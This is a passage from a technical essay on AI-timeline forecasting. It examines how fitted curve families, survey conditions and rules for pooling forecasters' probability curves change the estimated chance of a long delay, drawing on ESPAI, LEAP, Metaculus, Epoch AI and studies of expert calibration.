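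Nobody's answers constrain the curve at 400 years. The Weibull average there is 0.17% and the log-logistic average is 1.1%, so the sixfold difference has returned. Disagreement between respondents masks the effect of the choice of formula only at dates near some of their answers.

Adamczewski's summary figures run from the date for a 20% chance to the date for an 80% chance, which are 2048 and 2103 in his preferred analysis combining HLMI and FAOL. His result is good evidence that curve fitting has little effect on the published medians, but much weaker evidence about the last fifth of the probability, where more respondents' curves extend past their last answer. The original method's date of 2843 for an 80% chance of FAOL is well past even the 85th-percentile answer for a 90% chance, which was 500 years.

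The error band on the published graphs can make the tail look better established than it is. Adamczewski notes that the 95% band around the ESPAI curve measures how much the average might vary because the sample is finite. With hundreds of respondents, the band is narrow. It does not show how much respondents disagree. If every resampled set of answers is fitted with gamma curves, the band also does not show how the result would change with another family of distributions.

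### When the question stops at 2100

Other surveys avoid extrapolation by setting an end date. LEAP's AGI question, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, stops at 2100. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before then, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

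Without the assumption, the chance is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is about 2057 by linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. The median moves by only seven years, but the chance of waiting beyond 2065 rises from 25% to 40%.

The 2057 figure is also approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate questions, and multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, 95% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 15%, 50% and 80% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional chances for 2050 are 12%, 47.5% and 24%, with a median of 24%. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid the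 problem by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

The question is also about what panelists will agree on, and they might not agree until years after the capability exists. The definition could add to the delay, because a system that can do all the work doesn't count if it costs more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of wording before. A LEAP question asked what share of panelists would judge by 2030 that rapid AI progress had occurred, and a report presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. A forecast of panel agreement on AGI should likewise not be presented as the probability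 of AGI.

### Dates beyond the range on Metaculus

Every date question on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a range, and the person who writes the question chooses whether the upper end is open or closed. Forecasters can assign probability to dates past the upper end only if it is open, in which case the question can also resolve as later than that date. A question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved this way because the booster had not launched by the upper bound, 29 March 2022.

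Metaculus forecasters draw their own curves by combining up to five logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped, and setting a weight for each. To assign probability to AI arriving after the range ends, or never, a forecaster can slide one of these distributions all the way to the edge and adjust its weight while viewing the resulting curve. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* explained that in an early version, the software calculated the share beyond the range from the forecaster's curve, and forecasters could not set it by hand.

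The end date can still be so distant that it reveals little about the tail. The range for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) runs to December 2199. In August 2025, its community forecast had a median of July 2032, with a 25% chance of dates after December 2041 and a 1.4% chance of dates after 2199. The summary table did not show how the other 23.6% was spread between 2041 and 2199.

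Those figures allow a rough comparison with the standard families. A log-logistic curve through the median and the 75% date leaves a 1.6% chance after 2199, close to the community's 1.4%. A lognormal curve leaves 0.6%, and a Weibull curve less than 0.01%. Some of the resemblance to the log-logistic curve may come from the interface, where forecasters build their forecasts from logistic pieces, rather than from forecasters thinking in log-logistic terms.

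Scoring gives forecasters little reason to refine such a distant tail. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule under which people maximise their expected score by stating their true beliefs, but the platform averages each score from the question's opening to its scheduled close and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. The AGI question opened in August 2020, so if it resolved in July 2032, about 12 years of scores would be averaged with 167 years of zeros. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2199, no current forecaster would be alive to benefit from having expected the delay.

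Metaculus also adds a small probability to every date in a continuous forecast's range, mainly to prevent extreme scores. These additions make up about 1% of the total probability and are spread evenly over the range, so no date in it can have a probability of zero. They contribute noticeably to a tail of only a few percent.

### Conditions that leave delay out

Even a carefully estimated tail can exclude some delays on purpose. ESPAI respondents forecast HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which separates the difficulty of the technology from the chance that a war or other catastrophe interrupts research. The instruction is less clear about political delays. Respondents might disagree about whether a ban on training large models is a disruption to science or an ordinary policy.

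The pooled results suggest that the lack of this instruction in the FAOL questions cannot be the main reason for their later dates. HLMI had an 80% chance by 2110, while FAOL had only a 50% chance by 2116. For the missing instruction alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to put a nearly 40% chance on a disruption severe enough to prevent arrival before 2116.

The early dates would require an even higher chance of disruption. HLMI had reached 20% by 2031, but FAOL did not reach 10% until 2037. Disruption alone could explain this only if respondents gave it more than a 50% chance of blocking arrival by 2037. Few people could consistently believe both that and the lower figure for the following eight decades.

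Grace and colleagues keep the condition in their abstract, where the HLMI result begins with "If science continues undisrupted". Others tend to drop it when they repeat the number. Sarma and colleagues give the 2047 median without it, and Portfolio gives the 2042 median from the latest round with the definition of HLMI but not the condition. Readers of either could reasonably take the date as a forecast that already accounts for the chance of war and catastrophe.

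Because ESPAI asks only about feasibility, its dates also leave out the wait for adoption, which could be long. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives only an even chance that, within ten years of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will actually do half of them. Someone planning for changes in employment would need to add that wait to the ESPAI dates.

The AI Futures Project uses a broader condition, that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before the group adopted it in August 2026, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. But the forecasters had given the matter little thought, and some had assumed no such slowdowns. Making the assumption explicit removed that confusion.

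The group considers such a forecast more informative, and for some readers it is. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know how soon a milestone would arrive if it did nothing. But a foundation deciding whether to fund twenty years of research needs the overall chance of delay, whatever the cause. It would have to adjust Brendan Halstead's 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035 to account for a possible slowdown. If it sees a 25% chance that a slowdown will prevent arrival by then, the overall chance of arrival falls to 60%, and the chance of a longer wait rises from 20% to 40%.

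The omission is especially relevant to this group because its own AI 2040: Plan A describes a slowdown scenario in detail. A newspaper that reported the group's dates without the condition would leave out that kind of delay.

In Metaculus's conditional pairs, forecasters give the probability of an event both if another event happens and if it does not. With a separate forecast for that other event, a reader can calculate the overall probability. Once it is known whether the other event happened, Metaculus cancels the forecast for the branch that did not occur and leaves it unscored. Similarly, if a government slowdown occurred, a late arrival could no longer show whether the AI Futures Project's original dates had been too early.

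## What each pooling rule does to the tail

Once every respondent has a curve, an analyst must combine the hundreds of curves into one. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities at each date. Other analysts have taken medians, averaged dates, or averaged log odds. These rules often give similar results for the middle of the pooled curve but very different results for its tail.

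### Five rules

Suppose n forecasters have survival curves S₁(t) to Sₙ(t), and the analyst gives forecaster i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding to 1. Under equal weighting, each wᵢ is 1/n. The linear pool averages the probabilities at each date:

S_linear(t) = Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(t).

The median pool takes the middle probability at each date:

S_median(t) = median of S₁(t), …, Sₙ(t).

A trimmed pool lies between these two. The analyst sorts the probabilities at each date, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest:

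S_trimmed(t) = [1/(n − 2k)] × Σ S₍ⱼ₎(t), from j = k + 1 to j = n − k,

where S₍ⱼ₎(t) is the jth lowest probability at date t. If k is zero, this is the equally weighted linear pool, and if k is as large as possible, it is the median pool. A winsorised pool keeps the extreme forecasters but replaces their probabilities with the nearest ones that trimming would have left.

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability S into odds, S/(1 − S), and averages the logarithms:

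log[S_geo(t)/(1 − S_geo(t))] = Σ wᵢ log[Sᵢ(t)/(1 − Sᵢ(t))].

Quantile averaging combines dates instead of probabilities. If Qᵢ(p) is the date at which forecaster i's cumulative probability reaches p, the pooled date is

Q_average(p) = Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(p).

For example, if three people's 90% dates are 9, 22 and 65 years away, the pooled 90% date is 32 years away.

An analyst can also take the median of the dates, which gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities when the number of forecasters is odd. Tom Adamczewski noticed in his analysis for AI Impacts that the two curves match, but had not proved it. They match because the median date for probability p falls by time t exactly when more than half the forecasters reach p by then, and in that case the median probability at t is also at least p. With an even number, analysts usually average the two middle values, and the curves can then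 differ. For a panel of two, the median of the probabilities is the linear pool and the median of the dates is the quantile average. The difference is negligible in a survey of hundreds.

### Three forecasters and four tails

An invented panel shows how far the rules can diverge. Each of three forecasters has a lognormal curve for the wait until a milestone, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6 for all of them. Their medians are 4, 10 and 30 years. The first gives a wait of more than 50 years a chance of about one in 78,000, the second 0.4%, and the third 19.7%. With equal weights, the pooled forecasts are:

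| Rule | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Chance of a wait over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.8 years | 10.3 years | 42 years | 6.7% |
| Quantile averaging | 6.8 years | 14.7 years | 32 years | 2.0% |
| Median pool | 4.6 years | 10.0 years | 22 years | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.6 years | 10.7 years | 20 years | 0.2% |

Three of the four medians are within a year of each other, but the chance of a wait of more than 50 years is about thirty times as high under the linear pool as under the geometric mean of odds. The linear pool also has the earliest 10% date, so it gives more weight to both very early and very late arrival.

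Trimming one forecaster from each end of a panel of three leaves only the middle one, which gives the same result as the median pool. A larger panel allows smaller trims. In a panel of 30, with ten people holding each of the three forecasts, dropping the top and bottom 10% at each date lowers the chance of a wait over 50 years from 6.7% to 5.9%. Dropping 30% from each end lowers it to 1.9%, and dropping a third from each end lowers it to 0.4%, the same as the median pool.

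The median pool is the second forecaster's curve, because the three curves never cross. If the third forecaster moved her median from 30 years to 300, or decided that the milestone would never arrive, the pooled forecast would stay the same.

Quantile averaging is sensitive to a single very late forecast, which moves the whole pooled curve later. If the third forecaster's median moves to 100 years, the chance of a wait over 50 years rises to 32% under quantile averaging and 29% under the linear pool, so quantile averaging does not always produce the thinner tail at a given date. If even one forecaster gives the milestone less than a 90% chance of ever arriving, the quantile average has no 90% date.

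The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness. It is sensitive to very small tail probabilities, which depend more on the curve an analyst chooses than on the forecasters' answers. The first forecaster's 50% and 90% dates are 4 and about 9 years away, so her one-in-78,000 chance of a 50-year wait comes almost entirely from the lognormal formula. A log-logistic curve through the same two dates gives her a chance of about one in 1,400. Replacing only her curve raises the geometric mean of odds from 0.2% to 0.9% and leaves the linear pool at 6.7%.

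### The floor under the linear pool

No term in the linear pool can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its parts:

S_linear(t) ≥ wᵢ Sᵢ(t), for every forecaster i.

One long-tailed forecast is therefore enough to give the pool a long tail. In the example, the third forecaster's 19.7% has a weight of one third, so it contributes 6.6 of the pool's 6.7 percentage points. If she gave a 15% chance that the milestone will never arrive, the pooled survival probability could not fall below 5% at any date, even if the other two were certain of arrival within a decade. The same inequality holds for F(t), so one forecaster who expects very early arrival also raises the pooled probability of early arrival.

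The median pool has no such floor. Its chance of arrival can reach 100% even if almost half the forecasters put all their probability on "never". A trimmed pool has a floor only if the forecasters who do this outnumber those the analyst drops.

The linear pool preserves mistaken forecasts as well as dissenting ones. For example, some ESPAI respondents seem to have given a separate probability for each period instead of a cumulative one. If 5% of respondents did this, and each answer wrongly implied a 40% chance that HLMI would take more than 40 years, the error would add two percentage points to the pool's tail.

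The usual argument for medians and trimming is that they limit the influence of such outliers. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research and describe trimmed and winsorised averages as attractive when individual forecasts vary widely. They find little agreement in that research on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. But those comparisons concern single-number forecasts, where an outlier can only distort the answer, whereas the outliers in a pooled probability curve may come from the only people who have thought about a long delay.

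### Where the disagreement goes

The difference between averaging probabilities and averaging dates has an exact form. To draw a date at random from an equally weighted linear pool, pick one forecaster at random and then draw a date from her curve. Let μᵢ be the mean of forecaster i's curve and σᵢ² its variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean. The average squared date in the pool is (1/n) Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²). Subtracting the square of the pooled mean, μ̄², gives the pool's variance:

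Var(linear pool) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The first term is the forecasters' average individual uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between their means.

To draw from the quantile average, pick one probability u at random, read the date at that probability from every curve, and average the dates. The variance of that average depends on the covariances between the forecasters' dates:

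Var(quantile average) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Qᵢ(u), Qⱼ(u)) ≤ [(1/n) Σ σᵢ]² ≤ (1/n) Σ σᵢ².

The first inequality holds because a covariance cannot exceed the product of two standard deviations, and the second because the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares. The means do not appear in either one. Adding twenty years to every date on one forecaster's curve leaves all the covariances unchanged, so the pooled curve moves later without becoming wider.

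Cooke (2022) proves both results in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* and explains quantile averaging more simply. The pooled median is the average of the experts' medians, and the width of the pooled interval is the average of their interval widths. If one expert confidently forecasts the 2030s and another the 2080s, averaging their quantiles gives a narrow interval around 2060, a date both consider unlikely.

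In the three-forecaster panel, the average individual variance is 210 and the variance between the means is 177, both in squared years. The linear pool's variance is their sum, 387, which gives a standard deviation of about 20 years. The quantile average has a variance of 134 and a standard deviation of about 12 years. Its variance is lower than the average individual variance because the forecasters' curves have very different widths in years.

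Those unequal widths also explain why moving the third forecaster's median to 100 years had such a large effect. When a lognormal curve has a fixed spread on the log scale, a later median stretches it, so her forecast also became wider in years. Quantile averaging discards disagreement between the forecasters' centres but still includes the width of each forecast.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

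The effect of dropping the second term depends on how much experts disagree. Using the panel's first three rounds, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between forecasters, across all questions on which experts could express uncertainty.

Respondents to these questions gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for a future quantity. Murphy and colleagues fitted a beta or gamma curve to each person's three answers, combined the curves in a weighted linear pool, and split the pool's variance into the two terms above. One question asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answers for the 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, which are 19 percentage points apart. The pool's 25th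 and 75th percentiles were 7.3% and 34.6%, about 27 points apart. Individual uncertainty made up 53% of the variance on that question and 41% on a question about sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2030.

If arrival dates followed the same pattern, quantile averaging would produce a distribution with at most half the variance of the linear pool, and so at most about 70% of its standard deviation. But the LEAP questions asked about quantities at set dates, such as 2030, and many of those quantities were percentages that cannot exceed 100, whereas an arrival date has no upper limit. Also, half of each person's probability, the part below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, comes from fitted curves and strongly affects the variance. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

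The 2023 ESPAI answers allow a rough check on how much disagreement contributes to the spread in arrival dates. In the fixed-probabilities group, respondents gave the date by which they thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving. The middle 70% of those dates spanned about as wide a range as a typical respondent's own 80% interval. If both spreads follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, disagreement accounts for about 53% of the variance. This is close to the LEAP figure, although careless answers and misreadings would make the disagreement look larger than it is.

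### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Keeping all the disagreement can also be a mistake. In 2004 Hora proved that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to any number of forecasts and showed that if the individual forecasts have the right width, the pool is too wide.

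The proof uses Zᵢ, the value of forecaster i's cumulative curve at the date the event happened. A calibrated forecaster's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. A larger variance means her curves were too narrow, and a smaller one means they were too wide.

For a linear pool, the value at the outcome is the weighted average of the individual values:

Z_linear = Σ wᵢ Zᵢ.

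If each Zᵢ has a variance of 1/12 and the forecasts differ, Z_linear has a variance below 1/12, because averaging quantities that are not perfectly correlated reduces their variance. The pooled curves are therefore too wide.

Forecasters may disagree because they know different things. Suppose one understands chip supply, another understands algorithms, and both are calibrated. Someone who knew what both know could usually give a narrower forecast than either. The linear pool cannot combine their knowledge because it only averages their probability curves, which amounts to assuming that one of the two is right and nobody knows which. A linear pool of calibrated AI forecasters would therefore give too much probability to both long delays and very early arrival.

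The theorem doesn't settle what happens when forecasters are overconfident, as people usually are when they set ranges. The pool is then wider than the narrowest individual forecast, but it may still be too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that linear pools often work well in practice because the individual forecasts are frequently too narrow.

A formula shows what the result depends on. Suppose n equally weighted forecasters all have the same variance v for their Z values, and every pair of them has the same correlation r across questions. Then

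Var(Z_linear) = v × [1 + (n − 1) r]/n,

which approaches v × r in a large panel. If the forecasters are overconfident, with v equal to 1/9, the pool has the right width when r is 0.75. At a correlation of 0.9 it is still too narrow, and at 0.5 it is too wide.

The correlation r is high when the same events tend to surprise forecasters in the same direction. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches, which suggests that r is high, and a shared omission would raise it further. Nobody can estimate r for AI timelines without many resolved forecasts. The theorem rules out the linear pool as ideal for calibrated experts, but if experts are overconfident and have similar blind spots, even the common rule that produces the widest distribution could leave the tail too thin.

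### Mean and median pooling in ESPAI

The 2023 ESPAI results show how much the choice of pooling rule can matter with real survey answers. The table gives the dates when each pooled curve reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of arrival. Grace and colleagues use a linear pool of gamma curves, while Adamczewski uses a median pool of flexible curves and gives the two milestones equal weight.

| Pooled curve | 20% | 50% | 80% | Years from 20% to 80% |
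|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, linear pool | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 | 792 |
| HLMI and FAOL, median pool | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

The combined curve includes all the very late FAOL answers, yet it reaches 80% before the curve for HLMI alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule, because merging the milestones also changes the result. A linear pool that weights two groups equally is the average of the groups' own linear pools. The HLMI curve gives a 20% chance of arrival after 2110 and the FAOL curve about 50%, so a combined linear pool would give about 35%. The median pool gives less than 20%.

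Adamczewski's published summary of his own curves offers another check that does not depend on the gamma fits. In a quarter of the individual curves, the chance of arrival by 2103 is at most 25%, and in the next quarter it is at most 80%. The first quarter adds at least 19 percentage points to the average chance of later arrival (a quarter of 75%), and the next adds at least 5 (a quarter of 20%). Averaging his curves would therefore leave at least a 24% chance of arrival after 2103, while taking the median leaves 20%.

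Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations he examined. The median curve starts below the mean curve, overtakes it later, and concentrates its probability in fewer years. The FAOL answers show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a few give high ones, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Most respondents consider FAOL nearly certain by 2500, but a substantial minority still doubt it, which lowers the mean.

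In the extreme case, the median pool behaves like a majority vote. Suppose that at some date 49% of respondents are certain the milestone has arrived and 51% are certain it has not. The median probability is 0%. If one respondent in fifty switches from the second group to the first, the median jumps to 100%, while the mean moves only from 49% to 51%. In a polarised panel, the median curve therefore rises mostly around the date when the majority changes, and readers can infer little from the curve's width about how long the minority expects to wait.

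Adamczewski liked the median because it gives the same result whether one pools probabilities or dates. He rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low", although he thought the choice had a large effect on the results. The 2103 date is therefore weak evidence against the longer tails in the original analysis.

He would have considered the geometric mean of odds too, but the ESPAI answers made it unusable. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves reach values that a computer cannot distinguish from them. The odds for 0% are zero, so one such answer makes the pooled probability 0% regardless of the others. One answer of 100% likewise makes it 100%, and the formula is undefined if both appear. Rounding also introduces a bias, because computers store numbers very close to zero more precisely than numbers very close to one. A very high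 chance of arrival therefore rounds to 100% before an equally extreme low chance rounds to 0%.

Winsorising avoids the problem, for example by changing every probability below 1% to 1% and every probability above 99% to 99%. The pooled curve then depends heavily on the chosen limits. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the linear pool when he set the limits near 10% and 90%. He considered those limits too severe for a headline result, because the fixed-probabilities questions ask respondents about 10% and 90%.

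The argument for pooling with the geometric mean of odds is that extreme answers may carry information. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary averages are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity to extreme answers is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds, but it carries her error into the pooled forecast if she was merely overconfident.

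### What other surveys and reviews chose

Two earlier surveys of AI researchers also used medians, though in different ways. One of them, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. It fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's dates and pooled the curves by median, citing research that found advantages over quantile averaging. For a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, the pooled forecast was a 10% chance within 28 years, 50% within 56 and 90% within 99.

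Their results also include the plain average of the dates people gave, which is quantile averaging without fitted curves. Those averages are 58, 106 and 219 years. Here averaging dates more than doubled the 90% date, because a few people gave very distant dates, and the more distant a date is, the more it raises the average.

The effect would have been far larger if Gruetzemacher and colleagues had kept every answer. They treated any date more than 5,000 years away as "never" and excluded it from the numerical analysis. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave such an answer for the 99% scenario. This answer implied at least a 10% chance of no arrival within 5,000 years if a respondent gave it only for the 90% question, and more than a 90% chance if they gave it for all three questions. In a linear pool, these 15 people's answers would have left a permanent tail of between about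 1% and 9%, whereas the published curves rise to 100%.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) pool answers from a 2019 survey in a less common way. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's forecast, took the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters, and drew one gamma curve from those two medians. This curve gives a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107. They had planned to average probabilities, but switched because previous research suggested that the new method was more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. They reported both versions. The 50% date hardly changed, but the new curve was steeper than the averaged one.

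Zhang and colleagues suggest that the steepness comes partly from the gamma formula, which always rises to 100% and so rules out "never". But their other version averages the same gamma curves, so the formula cannot explain why the two versions differ. A likelier reason is that a single curve with typical parameters is only as wide as a typical individual's curve, and leaves out the disagreement between forecasters. In the three-forecaster panel, taking the median of the lognormal parameters would again give the second forecaster's curve, which has a 0.4% chance of a wait over 50 years.

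Taking the median of each parameter separately can also produce a forecast that nobody holds. The mean of a gamma curve is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three people's shapes are 1, 2 and 8, and their scales are 10, 60 and 20 years, which gives mean waits of 10, 120 and 160 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 20 years, so the pooled curve has a mean wait of 40 years, a third of the middle person's 120.

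Epoch AI used two pooling rules in the same review. For five quantitative models of when transformative AI will arrive, it used a linear pool, weighted by how much its staff trusted each model. It reasoned that the models start from different assumptions, so a model's weight can stand for the probability that its assumptions are right, and the overall probability is the weighted sum. For five forecasts based on judgement, including those of Metaculus and Samotsvety, it used the geometric mean of odds. It reasoned that each forecaster had already considered all the evidence, so the task was to combine their information.

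The pooled models give a 90% chance of arrival by 3022, and the pooled judgements give the same chance by 2107. Much of that gap comes from the forecasts themselves. Three of the models, with a combined weight of 47%, extrapolate from broad historical patterns and put the chance of arrival by 2100 at only 15 to 21%. In a linear pool, those three alone make the chance of arrival after 2100 at least about 38%, whatever the other two models imply.

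The five judgement forecasts allow a cleaner comparison of the rules. Pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives a 12% chance of arrival after 2100, while a linear pool of the same forecasts with Epoch AI's weights gives 15%. The difference is small because all five forecasts give at least a 67% chance of arrival by 2100.

Epoch AI's reason for treating the groups differently is open to question. Forecasters may disagree because they trust different models, and some of the judgements in the review draw directly on the models in the other group. To that extent, the argument for a linear pool of models also applies to the forecasters. Epoch AI warns that the pooled dates for the models depend even more on the pooling method than on the weights.

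## Which pooling rules have proved well calibrated

In the invented panel of three forecasters, the choice of pooling rule changed the chance of a wait over 50 years about thirtyfold. One can prove mathematically which rule gives the wider curve, but must compare forecasts with outcomes to learn which width is right. Researchers have tested the rules on forecasts of economic growth, Covid deaths and electricity prices, and on hundreds of questions put to expert panels. Two of the main tests gave opposite results for averaging quantiles.

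### Growth and inflation forecasts

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argued for quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*. They used the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each quarter, participants divide their probability among ranges of possible growth and inflation for the current calendar year. Lichtendahl and colleagues turned these probabilities into continuous curves, pooled the curves by averaging probabilities (the linear pool) and by averaging quantiles, and compared both pools with actual growth and inflation. The quantile average beat the linear pool whether the linear pool was too wide or too narrow.

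The second result is surprising because the quantile average is always the sharper of the two pools, so it should make a pool that is already too narrow worse. But the two pools also differ in shape, and Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that the quantile average's shape can make up for its narrowness.

In an invented example, two forecasters predict the arrival date with bell curves that have a standard deviation of ten years, one centred on 2035 and the other on 2065. Both pools have a mean of 2050, but the linear pool has two humps, while the quantile average is a single bell curve. The quantile average gives arrival in 2050 a 4.0% chance, compared with 1.3% for the linear pool. For 2065, the linear pool gives 2.0% and the quantile average 1.3%. Averaging quantiles is therefore more accurate when the milestone tends to arrive between the forecasters' central dates, and less accurate when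 one of the forecasters is right. The linear pool also gives a 15% chance of arrival after 2070, compared with 2% for the quantile average.

The economic evidence for quantile averaging has since weakened. Taylor and Meng repeated the comparison in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), using data to the end of 2023 and adding other forecasts. They scored each pool on the gap between its whole distribution and the outcome, so a good score requires both calibration and sharpness.

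| Forecasts | Quantile averaging compared with the linear pool |
|---|---|
| US growth | 0.2% worse |
| US inflation | 1.4% better |
| Euro-area growth | 1.3% worse |
| Euro-area inflation | 1.6% worse |
| Euro-area unemployment | 2.9% worse |
| US Covid deaths, 52 series | 5.0% worse |
| Nordic electricity prices | 1.2 to 2.6% worse |

Quantile averaging still has the advantage only on US inflation. Taylor and Meng's own method averages the curves at an angle between vertical, as in the linear pool, and horizontal, as in quantile averaging. The angle is fitted to past outcomes. This method beat the linear pool by 0.3% on average across the five economic series. On Covid deaths, simpler rules improved more on the linear pool. The median pool was 1.9% better, and a linear pool that dropped the forecasts with the most extreme means was 2.8% better.

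### Forty-nine expert panels

Cooke compared the rules on 49 studies since 2006, on subjects from ice sheets to tobacco. The 530 experts answered questions about unknown quantities and 580 calibration questions from their own fields, whose answers the researchers already knew. The studies used the classical model, a method Cooke published in 1991 that grades experts on the calibration questions and weights them accordingly.

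In the common version, each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every quantity. These three numbers create four bins, and a calibrated expert's outcomes should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N questions, let sⱼ be the share of outcomes that fell into bin j and pⱼ the share that should have. The accuracy score is

A = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)),

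where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If two of ten outcomes fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, one on each side, the score is 0.83. With six outside, three on each side, and the other four split evenly around the median, it drops to 0.002. Cooke treats a score below 0.05 as a failure, and only 140 of the 530 experts, or 26%, passed.

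A second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's probability is compared with a broad background distribution. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff usually get no weight. The analyst uses these weights in a linear pool. Cooke compared this performance-weighted pool with an equally weighted linear pool and quantile averaging.

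| Rule | Failures at the 5% level | Failures at the 0.1% level | Mean accuracy score | Mean informativeness | Studies with the best combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 3 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 40 |

Performance weighting looks best, but this comparison is in-sample, meaning the same questions were used to set the weights and to score the result. Cooke acknowledges this and refers to separate tests on questions held back from the weighting. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between quantile averaging and equal weights, since neither rule uses the outcomes.

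The equally weighted pool's pass rate is weaker evidence against ranges that were too wide than against ranges that were too narrow. If its 90% ranges contained all ten outcomes, five on each side of the median, its accuracy score would be 0.55, an easy pass. With twenty outcomes all inside the ranges and split evenly, the score would still be 0.24. No study had more than 21 calibration questions, so the test could detect ranges that were far too narrow but could hardly detect ranges that were too wide. Cooke's results show that quantile averaging often produced overconfident forecasts, but not that equal weighting produced ranges of the right width. The equally weighted pool's low informativeness is a reason to suspect that its ranges were sometimes too wide.

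An analyst could not have predicted which expert panels would score poorly under quantile averaging. In a study of earnings and IQ, quantile averaging scored a respectable 0.45. In an oil study whose experts were about equally informative on average, it scored about two in ten billion, while the equally weighted pool scored 0.88. The scores differed because of where the true values fell relative to the experts' ranges. The accuracy of the quantile average was only weakly related to the number of experts, the number of questions and the informativeness of the sharpest expert.

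Cooke recommends quantile averaging for interpolation. If experts have estimated how far a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, averaging the quantiles gives a sensible forecast for 15 kilometres, whereas a linear pool can be wider than either of the original estimates. The same reasoning would apply to a milestone that lies between two others in difficulty, but it does not apply to several people's forecasts of one milestone.

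### Why the two tests disagree

Cooke's panels contained many overconfident experts who often disagreed. In that case, quantile averaging gives a pooled range about as narrow as the experts' own, because it doesn't widen the range to reflect their disagreement. Economic forecasters, by contrast, work from the same official statistics, and by the last quarter much of the calendar year they are forecasting has already passed.

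The forecasters' calibration also changes with the horizon. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* summarises research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on the same survey from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts two to four quarters ahead, actual errors were two to four times as large as the forecasters' stated uncertainty. For forecasts less than three months ahead, they tended to overstate their likely errors. Data with many short-range forecasts therefore favour a sharper pooling rule more than long-range forecasts would. This is only a partial explanation, because Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging did better even when the linear pool was too narrow.

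The tests also measure different things. Cooke's accuracy score depends only on how often outcomes fall in each bin, so a narrow pool that misses too often fails however close the misses were. In a score based on the whole curve, sharpness elsewhere can make up for a near miss, so a pool can fail Cooke's test and still get a good overall score. Cooke's measure is more relevant to a planner who needs to know whether a stated 10% chance of long delay is really 10%.

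### The dispute over averaging log odds

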